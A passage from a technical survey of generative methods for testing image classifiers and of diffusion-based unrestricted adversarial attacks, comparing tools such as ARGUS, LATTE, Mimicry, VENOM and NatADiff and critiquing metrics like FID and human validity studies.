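Later tools stopped trying to cover the whole latent space and explored the area around individual seeds instead. They use a vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE), which has a learned list of vectors called a codebook. The encoder usually produces a grid of vectors, one for each part of the image, and the model replaces each with its nearest codebook entry before decoding. If the codebook contains (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), then (0.8, 0.1) becomes (1, 0). Training reduces the reconstruction error and keeps the encoder's outputs close to the codebook entries. Every part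 of a decoded image therefore comes from a code learned in training, although the parts may not fit together.

Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025), in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, use a VQ-VAE in a tool called ARGUS. It encodes a seed and an image from another class, then mixes the two:

$$z_{\text{new}}=(1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{seed}}+\lambda\,z_{\text{other}}.$$

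With λ at 0.2, mixing a seed coordinate of 2 with another of −1 gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4. ARGUS replaces the mixed vectors with codebook entries and decodes those entries into images. During training, one discriminator compares mixed latent vectors with those of real images, and another compares the decoded images with real ones. This pushes the model to make the mixtures resemble real images.

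Duan and colleagues made 30,000 images from each of ten seeds per dataset. They measured each image's similarity to its seed with SSIM, a score based on brightness, contrast and structure that equals 1 for identical images. They measured diversity by counting the different wrong labels the network gave. ADAPT, the strongest of the four older tools, changes pixels and adjusts which neurons it tries to activate based on what has worked so far.

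| Network | Method | SSIM | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | ARGUS, λ = 0.1 | 0.99 | 3.6 | 20.9% |
| | ARGUS, λ = 0.3 | 0.88 | 8.6 | 43.8% |
| | ADAPT | 0.75 | 3.4 | 19.6% |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | ARGUS, λ = 0.1 | 0.92 | 4.4 | 29.4% |
| | ARGUS, λ = 0.3 | 0.66 | 8.9 | 48.0% |
| | ADAPT | 0.55 | 8.2 | 38.9% |

Ten students also rated ARGUS's images as closer to the originals than the older tools' images. They did not judge which class each image belonged to, so the study does not show how many images kept their labels. Some may not have, because ARGUS deliberately adds features of another class. The experiments start at λ = 0.1, so they do not show how many errors come from encoding and decoding alone.

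### Anchor-driven generation

In June 2026, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, presented LATTE, which turns the same mixing into a search in many directions around each seed:

1. Encode the seed with a VQ-VAE.
2. Pick another class at random, then a random image from it, and encode that image as the anchor.
3. Divide the line from seed to anchor into ten equal steps and move E steps along it.
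4. Replace the result with codebook entries, decode it and run the network.
5. Repeat with new anchors until the budget runs out.

The default is E = 3, which gives the same mixture as ARGUS with λ = 0.3. LATTE omits the discriminators. More steps produced more failures, but the gain levelled off after three or four, and beyond five the images increasingly resembled the anchor.

When testing a single network, Duan and colleagues counted a failure whenever the network's prediction for a generated image differed from its prediction for the seed. On LeNet-5, LATTE averaged 2,875 failures, apparently per 10,000 images, compared with 2,314 for Mimicry, which searches for images near class boundaries, and 298 for SINVAD. LATTE also produced the widest range of wrong labels.

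Duan and colleagues measured realism as distance from the seed in the features of DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. On MNIST the average distance was 0.112 for LATTE, 0.135 for SINVAD and 0.159 for Mimicry. As with pixel distance, a small value does not guarantee that the generated image has the same class as the seed.

On the other datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all four of LATTE's average failure counts match ARGUS's published error rates at λ = 0.3 digit for digit. For VGG16, for example, ARGUS had an error rate of 55.13% and LATTE averaged 5,513 failures. The 2026 paper describes ten runs with 100 seeds and all 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas the ARGUS experiment used ten seeds and 50 of those classes. Exact agreement by chance is very unlikely, and the paper does not explain it. Someone needs to repeat these experiments before testers rely on the counts.

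Duan and colleagues also compared tools by how often two networks disagreed on 10,000 generated images:

| Dataset | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| FashionMNIST | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| SVHN | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

CIT4DNN's counts for FashionMNIST and SVHN correspond almost exactly to its 2024 fault rates for rare inputs, so it is unclear whether the counts come from new runs.

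Even if the counts are right, LATTE should find more disagreements than CIT4DNN because it moves every image towards another class, while CIT4DNN spreads its tests over the whole space. On MNIST, the network's predictions were less certain for LATTE's images than for those of the other tools. People may also be uncertain about these images. Duan and colleagues accept that a changed prediction is not necessarily an error, and nobody checked the labels.

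### Do latent intervals match differences that people care about?

Coverage is useful only if moving between intervals changes a meaningful feature of the data. Byun and colleagues assume that the model has learned these features and that the intervals represent distinct possibilities for them. Kang and colleagues found that a VAE's latent space agrees well with what people consider realistic, but this does not establish either assumption, because a set of realistic digits can still lack variety.

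The best evidence comes from comparing CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS on maps of boldness, broken strokes and slant. CIT4DNN ran for less than two minutes and DeepHyperion-CS for an hour. With ordinary and rare inputs combined, CIT4DNN filled significantly more map cells, although it had no information about those features. Using more intervals per dimension also filled more cells, but part of that gain must come from the larger number of tests. Covering every combination of intervals across any three dimensions takes at least 64 tests with four intervals per dimension and at least 8,000 with 20.

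Equally probable intervals differ in width. With 20 of them, those next to the centre are only 0.13 wide, while the outermost begin 1.64 from the centre and have no outer limit. Coverage therefore requires many tests among the most typical values, where neighbouring images may look alike. A single test in an outer interval counts as covering every value in it, from a slightly unusual slant to an extreme one.

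A dimension may also mix several features, which is called entanglement. Suppose one latent coordinate equals thickness plus slant, and the other equals thickness minus slant. Two digits of average thickness, one leaning left and one leaning right, have the coordinates (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Together they cover the low and high intervals of each coordinate, so one-way coverage is 100%, but thickness never varies. Covering every pair of intervals across the two coordinates solves this case, because a digit with two high coordinates must be thick. A feature spread over more than t dimensions can still go partly untested. Dola and colleagues argue that IDC doesn't need dimensions with recognisable meanings, since every feature must affect some interval. That is true, but it doesn't ensure that the tests vary each feature.

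A kind of input missing from the training data causes a more serious problem. If no training digit was a 7 with a bar through its stem, nothing in training leads the VAE to represent one in its latent space. A test set can then reach 100% coverage without a barred 7, and the filter in IDC may reject a real one as invalid. The classifier was probably trained on the same data, so the tests miss the inputs it is most likely to get wrong. Targeting rare latent vectors does not solve this, because they mostly represent unusual combinations of familiar features. Dola and colleagues motivate their work on rare inputs with a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky. A VAE trained on road scenes without trailers would be unlikely to generate that scene, however thoroughly a tester covered its latent space.

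## 2023 to 2026: diffusion models as generators of adversarial examples

Attackers had trouble generating ImageNet photographs with GANs, much as testers did with VAEs. Since 2023, many researchers who study unrestricted attacks have instead used diffusion models, which generate convincing photographs and let an attacker intervene at many denoising steps. *IDATA* (2026) uses invertible diffusion for transfer attacks, and *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) extends the approach to laser-scanner data.

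### Why GANs fell out of use

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, attribute the flaws in GAN-generated adversarial examples partly to training. A GAN learns to decode ordinary random vectors, so it may decode poorly those that a classifier's gradient has shifted. Its latent space also has few dimensions, so a modest shift can alter the whole image. A diffusion attack can spread its changes over 200 small steps, and later denoising corrects some of the resulting distortion.

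Their ImageNet results only partly support this account. They measured precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones in a network's features. Attacking a classifier lowered BigGAN's precision from 0.95 to 0.81 and the diffusion model's from 0.94 to 0.90. But FID, an image-quality score explained below, worsened by about 31% for both. By that measure, the diffusion model's adversarial images were better mainly because its ordinary images were already better.

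### Adding the classifier's gradient during denoising

Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, let the attacker describe a picture in words and choose the wrong class y<sub>a</sub> that the classifier should give it. Stable Diffusion then generates the picture from random noise. After each denoising step, the program decodes the latent z<sub>t−1</sub> into an image x<sub>t−1</sub> and computes

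$$g_t=\nabla\log p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1}),\qquad v_t=\beta v_{t+1}+(1-\beta)g_t,\qquad z^*_{t-1}=z_{t-1}+s\,v_t .$$

Here p<sub>f</sub> is the classifier's confidence and s sets the strength of the push. The steps count down, so v<sub>t+1</sub> is the previous push. The program averages it with the new gradient, using a weight β of 0.5. It stops pushing when the classifier predicts y<sub>a</sub> and resumes if further denoising undoes the change. If two attempts fail, it leaves the push on for later attempts.

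AdvDiff used a simpler form of the same idea in 2023:

$$x^*_{t-1}=x_{t-1}+\sigma_t^2\,s\,\nabla\log p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1}),$$

where σ<sub>t</sub> is the spread of the random noise in that step. It also uses the gradient from the finished image to adjust the starting noise, then generates the image again. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *AdvDiffuser*, perturbed the predicted images during denoising and tried to protect the regions most important to the class. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, combine gradient guidance with a map of important regions, which they use to bring in content from a reference image.

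This kind of guidance may change the picture very little. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) generated images from the same noise with and without the guidance and found almost no visible difference. The gradient of an ordinary classifier tends to add a faint pattern, much like a norm-bounded attack on a generated picture. This helps preserve the label, because the result stays close to an image that presumably showed the right class. It also makes the attack less likely to transfer, since other classifiers may not respond to the same pattern.

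NatADiff therefore tries to add visible features of the wrong class. It estimates the finished picture at each step, makes several transformed copies and averages the classifier's scores over them. A faint pattern that depends on exact pixel positions seldom survives this averaging. The program also gives the diffusion model a prompt that names both classes, such as "toilet paper and tiger". It replaces the model's noise estimate with

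$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon(z_t)+(1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_{\text{true}}+\mu\,\rho\,v_{\text{both}}-s\,b_t\,g .$$

The first term is the estimate without a prompt. Each v is the change in that estimate when the prompt names the true class or both classes, g is the classifier's gradient scaled to length 1, and b<sub>t</sub> is the noise level. With ω and ρ at 7.5 and μ at 0.2, the true-class prompt has a weight of 6 and the joint prompt has a weight of 1.5. At some steps, the program adds noise back and denoises again, giving the model more chances to repair the picture.

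### Starting from a photograph

Other attacks find a noisy latent that reproduces a real photograph, then change it. This is possible because DDIM, a common sampling method, adds no fresh randomness, so its steps can run approximately backwards:

$$z_{t+1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\hat\varepsilon .$$

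The fraction estimates the latent without noise, and the equation mixes this estimate with slightly more noise than before. *SCA* (2024) then changes the noisy latent x<sub>T</sub> by

$$\delta\approx\eta\,\nabla_{x_T}\mathcal L\big(F(\hat x_0),y\big),$$

where x̂<sub>0</sub> is the denoised picture, F the classifier, y the true class and η the step size. A limit on the change in meaning restrains the search. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) describes fooling the classifier and staying similar to the photograph as conflicting goals.

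Chen et al. (2023) introduced ACA, an early attack of this kind, in *Content-Based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*. In their slides, they assume that moving along a well-trained model's manifold "naturally ensures the photorealism" of the result. DiffAttack, from the same year, also changes the latent but uses the diffusion model's attention maps to preserve the layout. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) skips denoising and searches the latent space of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, with a soft limit on pixel changes. It produces smoother changes than ordinary pixel attacks.

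### Changing the text condition

*SD-NAE* (2023) leaves the starting noise alone and changes the vector that represents the class word. For the prompt "a photo of a cat", it adjusts the vector e for "cat" to a new vector ê. In outline, it minimises

$$\mathcal L\big(f(G(z,\hat e)),y_a\big)+\lambda R(\hat e,e),$$

where G is the diffusion model and y<sub>a</sub> the wrong class. The first term rewards fooling the classifier, and the second penalises moving far from the original word, so that the picture still shows a cat.

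The second term restricts the word's vector but not what the picture shows. *SCA* advises against changing the text condition because it carries so much of the image's meaning. In Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues' tests, some of SD-NAE's pictures no longer matched their labels. The average LPIPS distance between attacked and unattacked pictures was 0.56 for SD-NAE, compared with 0.06 for VENOM.

### Success and transfer

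Collins and colleagues compared several attacks on ResNet-50. They generated 2,000 images in each NatADiff run and tested the images from every attack on eight other ImageNet classifiers. The table shows error rates for three of these classifiers. ViT-H is a large transformer, a different kind of network from ResNet-50.

| Images | ResNet-50 (attacked) | Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained ResNet | ViT-H |
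|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 7.6% | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| PGD (pixel noise) | 99.4% | 11.8% | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 47.1% | 35.3% | 28.4% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 53.3% | 49.8% | 41.8% |
| Gradient guidance as in AdvDiff, similar class | 99.9% | 42.5% | 38.7% | 29.7% |
| NatADiff, random class | 96.9% | 60.1% | 55.3% | 36.8% |
| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 45.3% |

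NatADiff's images transferred best when the target was the class whose name was closest in meaning to the true one. People also confuse these classes most easily. Collins and colleagues mention similar dog breeds, where a wrong answer may not seem a serious mistake. NatADiff is also slow, taking about 103 seconds per image, or 57 hours for a run of 2,000 images on a single graphics card.

The unaltered photographs are a fair baseline for DiffAttack and ACA, which start from photographs, but not for attacks that generate images from scratch, because Stable Diffusion may draw the wrong thing even without an attack. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues found that ResNet-50 correctly classified only 40% of Stable Diffusion's unattacked images when the prompts used ImageNet class names. "Drake" and "black widow" were among the names that caused problems, presumably because Stable Diffusion may draw a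 musician and a film character instead of a duck and a spider.

Keeping only the 466 names that caused less trouble raised ResNet-50's accuracy on unattacked images to 72%. VENOM then fooled ResNet-50 with 99.2% of its images. The same images fooled Inception-v3 50.4% of the time, MLP-Mixer 50.8% and a vision transformer 35.0%. Since ResNet-50 already got 28% of the unattacked images wrong, many of the other networks' errors might have occurred without the attack.

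NatADiff may have a similar baseline. In a test with 50 images and very weak classifier guidance, ResNet-50, the classifier under attack, misclassified 38% of the images, and the eight other classifiers misclassified between 26% and 38%. The similar rates suggest that many of these images were hard to classify or badly drawn, rather than tailored to ResNet-50. NatADiff's best transfer rates are well above this level, so its attack probably adds errors that transfer, but fewer than the comparison with photographs suggests.

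### When the picture becomes the wrong class

Gradient guidance towards "toilet paper" can succeed by turning the tiger into toilet paper. The guidance roughly multiplies an image's probability under the prompt by the s-th power of the classifier's confidence in the wrong class. Suppose the prompt "tiger" makes a clear tiger 1,000 times as likely as a roll of toilet paper, and the classifier's confidence in "toilet paper" is 1% for the tiger and 99% for the roll. The tiger is still about ten times as likely as the roll when s is 1, but the roll becomes about ten times as likely as the tiger when s is 2.

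Each attack has some protection against this:

- AdvDiff makes many small changes.
- VENOM stops pushing once it has fooled the classifier.
- NatADiff starts using the classifier's gradient only after the first 30% of the denoising, and gives the joint prompt a low weight.
- AdvDiffuser protects important regions.
- SD-NAE and the attacks on photographs limit the change to the word or the picture.

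All of these make the image less likely to change class, but none establishes the class of the finished image independently of the classifier under attack.

Dai and colleagues asked 20 participants to look for changed labels in five images per digit from AdvDiff and five from Song and colleagues' GAN attack. The participants flagged 10.2% of AdvDiff's images and 42.5% of the GAN's. Each rate comes from 1,000 judgements but apparently only 50 different images, so it is less precise than a rate from 1,000 different images would be. In Song and colleagues' own study, judges accepted about 85% of the GAN's images, but that study used majority votes and different classifiers. The AdvDiff study is evidence that diffusion preserves the labels of digits better than the GAN attack does, but it doesn't show how often ImageNet pictures change class.

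### What FID measures

For photographs, most of these papers rely on image-quality scores, above all the Fréchet Inception Distance. FID passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through the Inception network and records its internal features. It then compares the sets' average features m and their covariances C, which describe how the features vary together:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert m_r-m_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C_r+C_g-2(C_rC_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

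Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower FID is better. With a single feature, the formula is the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the averages are 5 and 8 and the standard deviations are 2 and 4, FID is 9 + 4 = 13.

FID does not use the labels. If a program requests 500 tigers and 500 rolls of toilet paper and the generator swaps them, every label is wrong, but the FID is as good as if every request had succeeded. FID also describes only the whole set, so it can't show whether a particular image is valid.

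This happened in practice when Collins and colleagues increased μ, the weight of NatADiff's joint prompt:

| μ | Average error rate, nine classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.1% | 67.7 |
| 0.2 | 56.8% | 66.5 |
| 0.4 | 65.1% | 63.4 |
| 0.5 | 69.5% | 61.7 |

Both measures were best at the highest setting of μ, but Collins and colleagues looked at the pictures and saw that large values produced some with both objects and others with only the wrong class. They chose 0.2, which also gave the best FID when they used ImageNet-A's misclassified photographs as the real set.

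FID also depends on the number of images. With the same prompt and settings, NatADiff scored 66.5 on 2,000 images and 201.1 on 150. Scores from different experiments are comparable only if the image sets are of similar size.

### Quality scores against human ratings

Fazlija and colleagues studied six attacks. NCF, cAdv and SemAdv change colours, and the other three use diffusion. Participants rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and they noticed the changes made by all six attacks. The researchers also calculated a Fréchet distance for each attack, using the same formula with features from DINOv2. Each attack tried to alter 2,966 photographs, and multiplying that number by the attack's success rate gives the number of images in its set.

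| Attack | Success rate | Images | Average human rating | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 92.2% | 2,735 | −1.69 | 147 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 914 | −1.67 | 548 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1,341 | −1.39 | 696 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 1,270 | −1.16 | 793 |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | 421 | −1.06 | 1,329 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 241 | −0.52 | 1,865 |

The Fréchet distance ranks the attacks in exactly the opposite order to people. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that such scores cannot replace human judges, but differences in the number of images per attack may explain much of the reversal. Smaller sets tend to get larger distances, and the distances here rise almost exactly as the sets shrink. A fair test would use the same number of images from each attack.

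Their comparison of scores for individual images avoids this problem. They tried 15 measures that compare an altered picture with its original, and even the best seldom correlated above 0.3 with the human ratings. The ratings also cast doubt on ACA's assumption that staying on the manifold ensures photorealism. Many of its pictures were new scenes that only vaguely resembled the originals, with the main object drawn in an abstract way. But participants rated how altered the pictures looked, not what they showed, so the study does not measure whether the pictures kept their labels.

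### Purification by diffusion

DiffPure uses a diffusion model as a defence. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the input image, removes the noise with the model and passes the result to the classifier. The added noise masks a faint adversarial pattern but leaves the main shapes, from which the model rebuilds a clean picture. If an image of a tiger has been changed into an image of a roll of toilet paper, it should therefore still show a roll after purification.

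Dai and colleagues and Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues tested DiffPure against attacks on ResNet-50. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong pixel attacks.

| Tested by | Attack | Success without defence | Success after DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | AutoAttack | 95.1% | 22.2% |
| | Song and colleagues' method with BigGAN | 96.8% | 40.1% |
| | AdvDiff, towards a chosen class | 99.8% | 41.6% |
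| | AdvDiff, away from the true class | 99.5% | 75.2% |
| Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues | VENOM | 99.2% | 43.7% |
| | AdvDiff | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| | SD-NAE | 55.2% | 55.2% |

DiffPure removed more than half of VENOM's successes, which suggests that many of them depended on a faint pattern. It did not change SD-NAE's success rate. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues say that nearly half of SD-NAE's pictures were invalid, though they give no count, and purification cannot restore an object that a picture never showed. AdvDiff's high success rate when it pushes pictures away from the true class could have a similar cause, since such a push can succeed by erasing the object. Some errors after purification may also come from the generator, because ResNet-50 misclassified 28% of the unattacked pictures.

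Collins and colleagues report that DiffPure reduced NatADiff's average success rate by only 7.9%, and that cropping, rotating and removing colour had little effect. These results fit their aim of making visible changes instead of faint patterns. DiffPure sometimes damaged the images enough to cause new errors in classifiers that were not under attack.

Adversarial training helped most against the kind of attack used in training, as it had with GANs and VAEs. Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST images generated by AdvDiff, 1,000 per class. Its accuracy under a new AdvDiff attack was 32.0%, compared with 7.9% after ordinary training and 13.5% after training on PGD images. Under a PGD attack, the network trained on AdvDiff images had an accuracy of 16.8%, compared with 79.2% for the one trained on PGD images.

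## 2024 to 2026: StyleGAN and diffusion models in software testing

SINVAD's VAE blurs photographs and mixes an image's features together in one vector, so software testers looked for a better generator while attackers were adopting diffusion models. Some testers used StyleGAN, a GAN that lets a search control shape, texture and colour separately, and others used diffusion models.

### Mixing two images layer by layer

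An ordinary GAN feeds a random vector into the first layer of its generator. StyleGAN first passes the vector through a mapping network, whose output w has a separate part, called a style vector, for each layer. In StyleGAN2, the first three style vectors mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and smaller structures, and the last ones control colour. Replacing the last style vectors of a blue car with those of a white truck would therefore mainly change the car's colour.

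Mimicry, the tool presented in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, uses this structure to find boundary inputs:

1. Choose a source class, such as "5", and generate an image of it. If the classifier gives another answer, try again.
2. Take the class with the second-highest confidence, such as "6", as the target, and generate style vectors for it.
3. Mix the two sets of style vectors, decode the result and run the classifier.
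4. Use an evolutionary algorithm to vary the mixture until the budget runs out. It favours mixtures that balance the two confidences and mixtures that differ from earlier ones.

Each layer l has its own mixing weight:

$$w'_l=\kappa_l\,w_l^{\text{source}}+(1-\kappa_l)\,w_l^{\text{target}}.$$

If the source has a weight of 0.9 in the early layers and 0.3 in the last ones, the image keeps most of the source's shape but takes most of its colour from the target. Mimicry can change the target during the search if the boundary with another class turns out to be closer. It needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its gradients.

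If p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the confidences in the source class and its rival, the search tries to reduce

$$\frac{|p_1-p_2|}{p_1+p_2}.$$

The experiments measure success by the distance to the boundary, which is the straight-line distance from the classifier's full list of confidences to an ideal list with 0.5 for each of the two classes and 0 for the rest. Suppose the classifier gives an image 0.56 for "5", 0.40 for "6" and 0.04 for "8". The search score is 0.16/0.96, or 0.17, and the distance is

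$$\sqrt{0.06^2+0.10^2+0.04^2}\approx0.12 .$$

A classifier that gives one class a confidence of 1 is at a distance of 0.71. The search score and the distance can conflict. If the classifier gives every digit a confidence of 0.1, the search score is 0, the best possible, but the distance is 0.63.

### Five classifiers and two older tools

Mimicry was tested on five WideResNet-50-2 classifiers, one for each dataset in the table below. Their accuracy was 81% on CIFAR-10, 82% on ImageNet and above 90% on the other three datasets. The evaluation compared Mimicry with SINVAD and, on datasets whose images DeepJanus's curve model could represent, with DeepJanus. Each tool searched for ten boundary inputs per class and could query the classifier up to 15,000 times per input.

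Mimicry's images were the closest to the boundary on every dataset. The difference was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with SINVAD on MNIST. Mimicry did well partly because its search score is so similar to the measure of success. It was slower, taking about 80 seconds per 15,000 queries on the small images and 413 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 3 to 8 seconds for SINVAD.

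About 20 people per dataset looked at ten images from each tool and selected every class they recognised. An image escapes if the classifier no longer ranks the source class in its top two.

| Dataset | Tool | Escaped | Valid | People saw the source class | People saw the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 0% | 97% | 46% | 42% |
| | SINVAD | 1% | 79% | 36% | 27% |
| | DeepJanus | 2% | 83% | 69% | 9% |
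| FashionMNIST | Mimicry | 0% | 94% | 42% | 28% |
| | SINVAD | 5% | 76% | 27% | 21% |
| | DeepJanus | 13% | 82% | 27% | 21% |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 1% | 87% | 24% | 33% |
| | SINVAD | 23% | 67% | 13% | 23% |
| | DeepJanus | 28% | 79% | 33% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 0% | 80% | 47% | 9% |
| | SINVAD | 30% | 59% | 26% | 12% |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 7% | 71% | 19% | 6% |
| | SINVAD | 59% | 71% | 24% | 6% |

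Mimicry's images were valid most often, though its lead on ImageNet was negligible. People usually recognised something in its ImageNet images, but it was the source or target class only a quarter of the time. The classifier was about equally confident in two classes that most people did not see. SINVAD did slightly better on this measure because it mainly blurred existing photographs, which left the original object recognisable.

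### When people cannot decide either

On MNIST, people's answers for Mimicry's images were split almost as evenly as the classifier's confidences. These averages do not show whether each image divided people or whether about half the images were clear examples of each class. The two cases have different implications for the classifier:

| What people see | Classifier balanced between the classes | Classifier sure of the target class |
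|---|---|---|
| Clearly the source class | It hesitates over a clear image, even if its top answer is right | It has failed |
| Some see one class, some the other | Its confidences match the ambiguity | Neither label is wrong, but it is too confident |
| Clearly the target class | It hesitates over a clear image | It is right and the expected label is wrong |

If people are evenly divided on whether an image shows a 5 or a 6, a classifier that gives 0.49 to "5" and 0.51 to "6" has not made a mistake. A near-even split is a fault only when the image is clear to people. Distance to the boundary therefore measures how precisely a tool has located the boundary, not how many faults it has found.

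A fairer way to test a classifier on an ambiguous image would be to compare its confidences with the share of people who choose each class. If 12 of 20 people see a 5 and the other eight see a 6, a classifier that gives 0.60 to 5 and 0.40 to 6 matches them exactly. The comparison needs many judgements per image, because even when opinion is evenly divided, a sample of 20 people can easily split 13 to 7. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* describes generating unambiguous boundary inputs for high-resolution images as an open problem.

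### Pulling vectors towards the average

StyleGAN has another control, called truncation, which *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* studied in February 2026. Truncation moves a vector w towards the average vector w̄:

$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w).$$

At ψ = 1 the vector doesn't change, and as ψ approaches 0, every image approaches the one generated from the average vector. If a coordinate is 1.2 and its average is 0.2, setting ψ to 0.6 moves it to 0.8. Lower values of ψ usually give more realistic but less varied images.

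The study used truncation in three ways. The first fixed ψ, then mixed style vectors as Mimicry does, using a binary search to find the smallest mixture that changed the classifier's prediction. The second, adaptive truncation, lowered ψ separately for each seed until the image was acceptable, then mixed style vectors. The third only lowered ψ, without mixing, until the prediction changed. An automatic filter rejected images that had changed too much during the search.

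For each setting, two people examined 25 images that had changed the classifier's answer and decided whether each was a valid example of its source class. Images judged valid count as confirmed failures of the classifier. Diversity is the average LPIPS distance between confirmed failures, and the last column is the number of confirmed failures divided by the number of seeds tried.

| Dataset | Setting | Confirmed, out of 25 | Diversity | Confirmed per 100 seeds |
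|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mixing, no truncation | 11 | 0.19 | 2.2 |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 0.15 | 4.4 |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 17 | 0.14 | 3.8 |
| | Mixing, adaptive ψ | 15 | 0.25 | 9.3 |
| | Truncation alone | 19 | 0.16 | 3.8 |
| FashionMNIST | Mixing, no truncation | 23 | 0.24 | 5.3 |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 24 | 0.17 | 6.1 |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 25 | 0.17 | 4.8 |
| | Mixing, adaptive ψ | 22 | 0.21 | 13.0 |
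| | Truncation alone | 25 | 0.23 | 26.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing, no truncation | 13 | 0.42 | 4.7 |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 17 | 0.38 | 10.8 |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 16 | 0.34 | 13.6 |
| | Mixing, adaptive ψ | 13 | 0.42 | 5.1 |
| | Truncation alone | 16 | 0.39 | 6.0 |

Fixed truncation at 0.6 made the images less diverse on all three datasets and raised the number of confirmed failures, but only the increase on MNIST is large enough to be convincing. The difference on CIFAR-10 was four images out of 25, which could easily be due to chance. On FashionMNIST, nearly every image was already valid without truncation, so there was little room for improvement.

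Adaptive truncation saved the most seeds on MNIST. Of its 15 confirmed failures, 12 came from seeds that the program would have discarded without truncation. On CIFAR-10 it was barely better than no truncation. The best setting therefore depends on the dataset, so a tester would have to find it by trial.

### One search with three kinds of generator

These results all come from one type of generator. Older comparisons between VAEs, GANs and other generators also used different search programs, so it was unclear whether the generator or the search program caused the differences in results. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model. Later work calls this benchmark GIFTbench.

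There were five tasks: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, and the "teddy bear" and "pizza" classes of ImageNet. The GANs took the requested class as an input. The diffusion model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the team trained further on each task and steered with a text prompt. For each generator and task, they made 100 seeds and kept those that the classifier labelled correctly. The search then ran as follows:

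1. Make 25 copies of the seed's latent vector and add a little random noise to each.
2. Decode them and compute the classifier's margin for each image, as DeepJanus does.
3. If a margin is negative, return that image.
4. Otherwise, keep the ten vectors with the lowest margins. Combine random pairs of them and add noise to produce 15 new vectors.
5. Double the amount of noise if the best margin has not improved, and reset it if it has.
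6. Return to step 2, up to 250 times.

The program also keeps every latent value within the range seen in a sample of ordinary vectors. It ran once with a small initial noise step and once with a step ten times larger.

In all, 364 people judged the images, with two people judging each one. In the table, an image is valid only if both people assigned it a class. The label preservation rate is again a share of the valid images.

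| Task | Generator | Misclassified, larger step | Valid | Label preserved | True failures, larger step | True failures, smaller step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 74% | 49% | 36 | 2 |
| | GAN | 96 | 70% | 63% | 42 | 5 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 40% | 34% | 12 | 6 |
| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 39% | 31% | 8 | 7 |
| | GAN | 83 | 36% | 50% | 15 | 5 |
| | Diffusion | 95 | 23% | 18% | 4 | 15 |
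| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 31% | 33% | 4 | 5 |
| | GAN | 69 | 32% | 23% | 5 | 4 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 62% | 69% | 37 | 29 |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 100% | 64% | 9 | 9 |
| | GAN | 85 | 84% | 32% | 23 | 23 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 94% | 56% | 46 | 39 |
| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 80% | 75% | 15 | 21 |
| | GAN | 99 | 87% | 51% | 44 | 36 |
| | Diffusion | 73 | 100% | 86% | 63 | 65 |

With the larger step, the searches produced 1,104 misclassified images, and people confirmed 363 of them, about a third, as true failures. This validity rate is not directly comparable with that of the 2022 validity study, which left out images on which its two judges disagreed. Here, such images count against the generator.

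A VAE was good enough for MNIST, where it produced three times as many true failures as the diffusion model and preserved labels at a rate not significantly different from the GAN's. Maryam and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model was at a disadvantage there because it had originally been trained on colour images. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the diffusion model found the most true failures. The VAE had high preservation rates on ImageNet, but its images were so poor that the classifier recognised only 14 of 100 teddy bear seeds and 25 of 100 pizza seeds.

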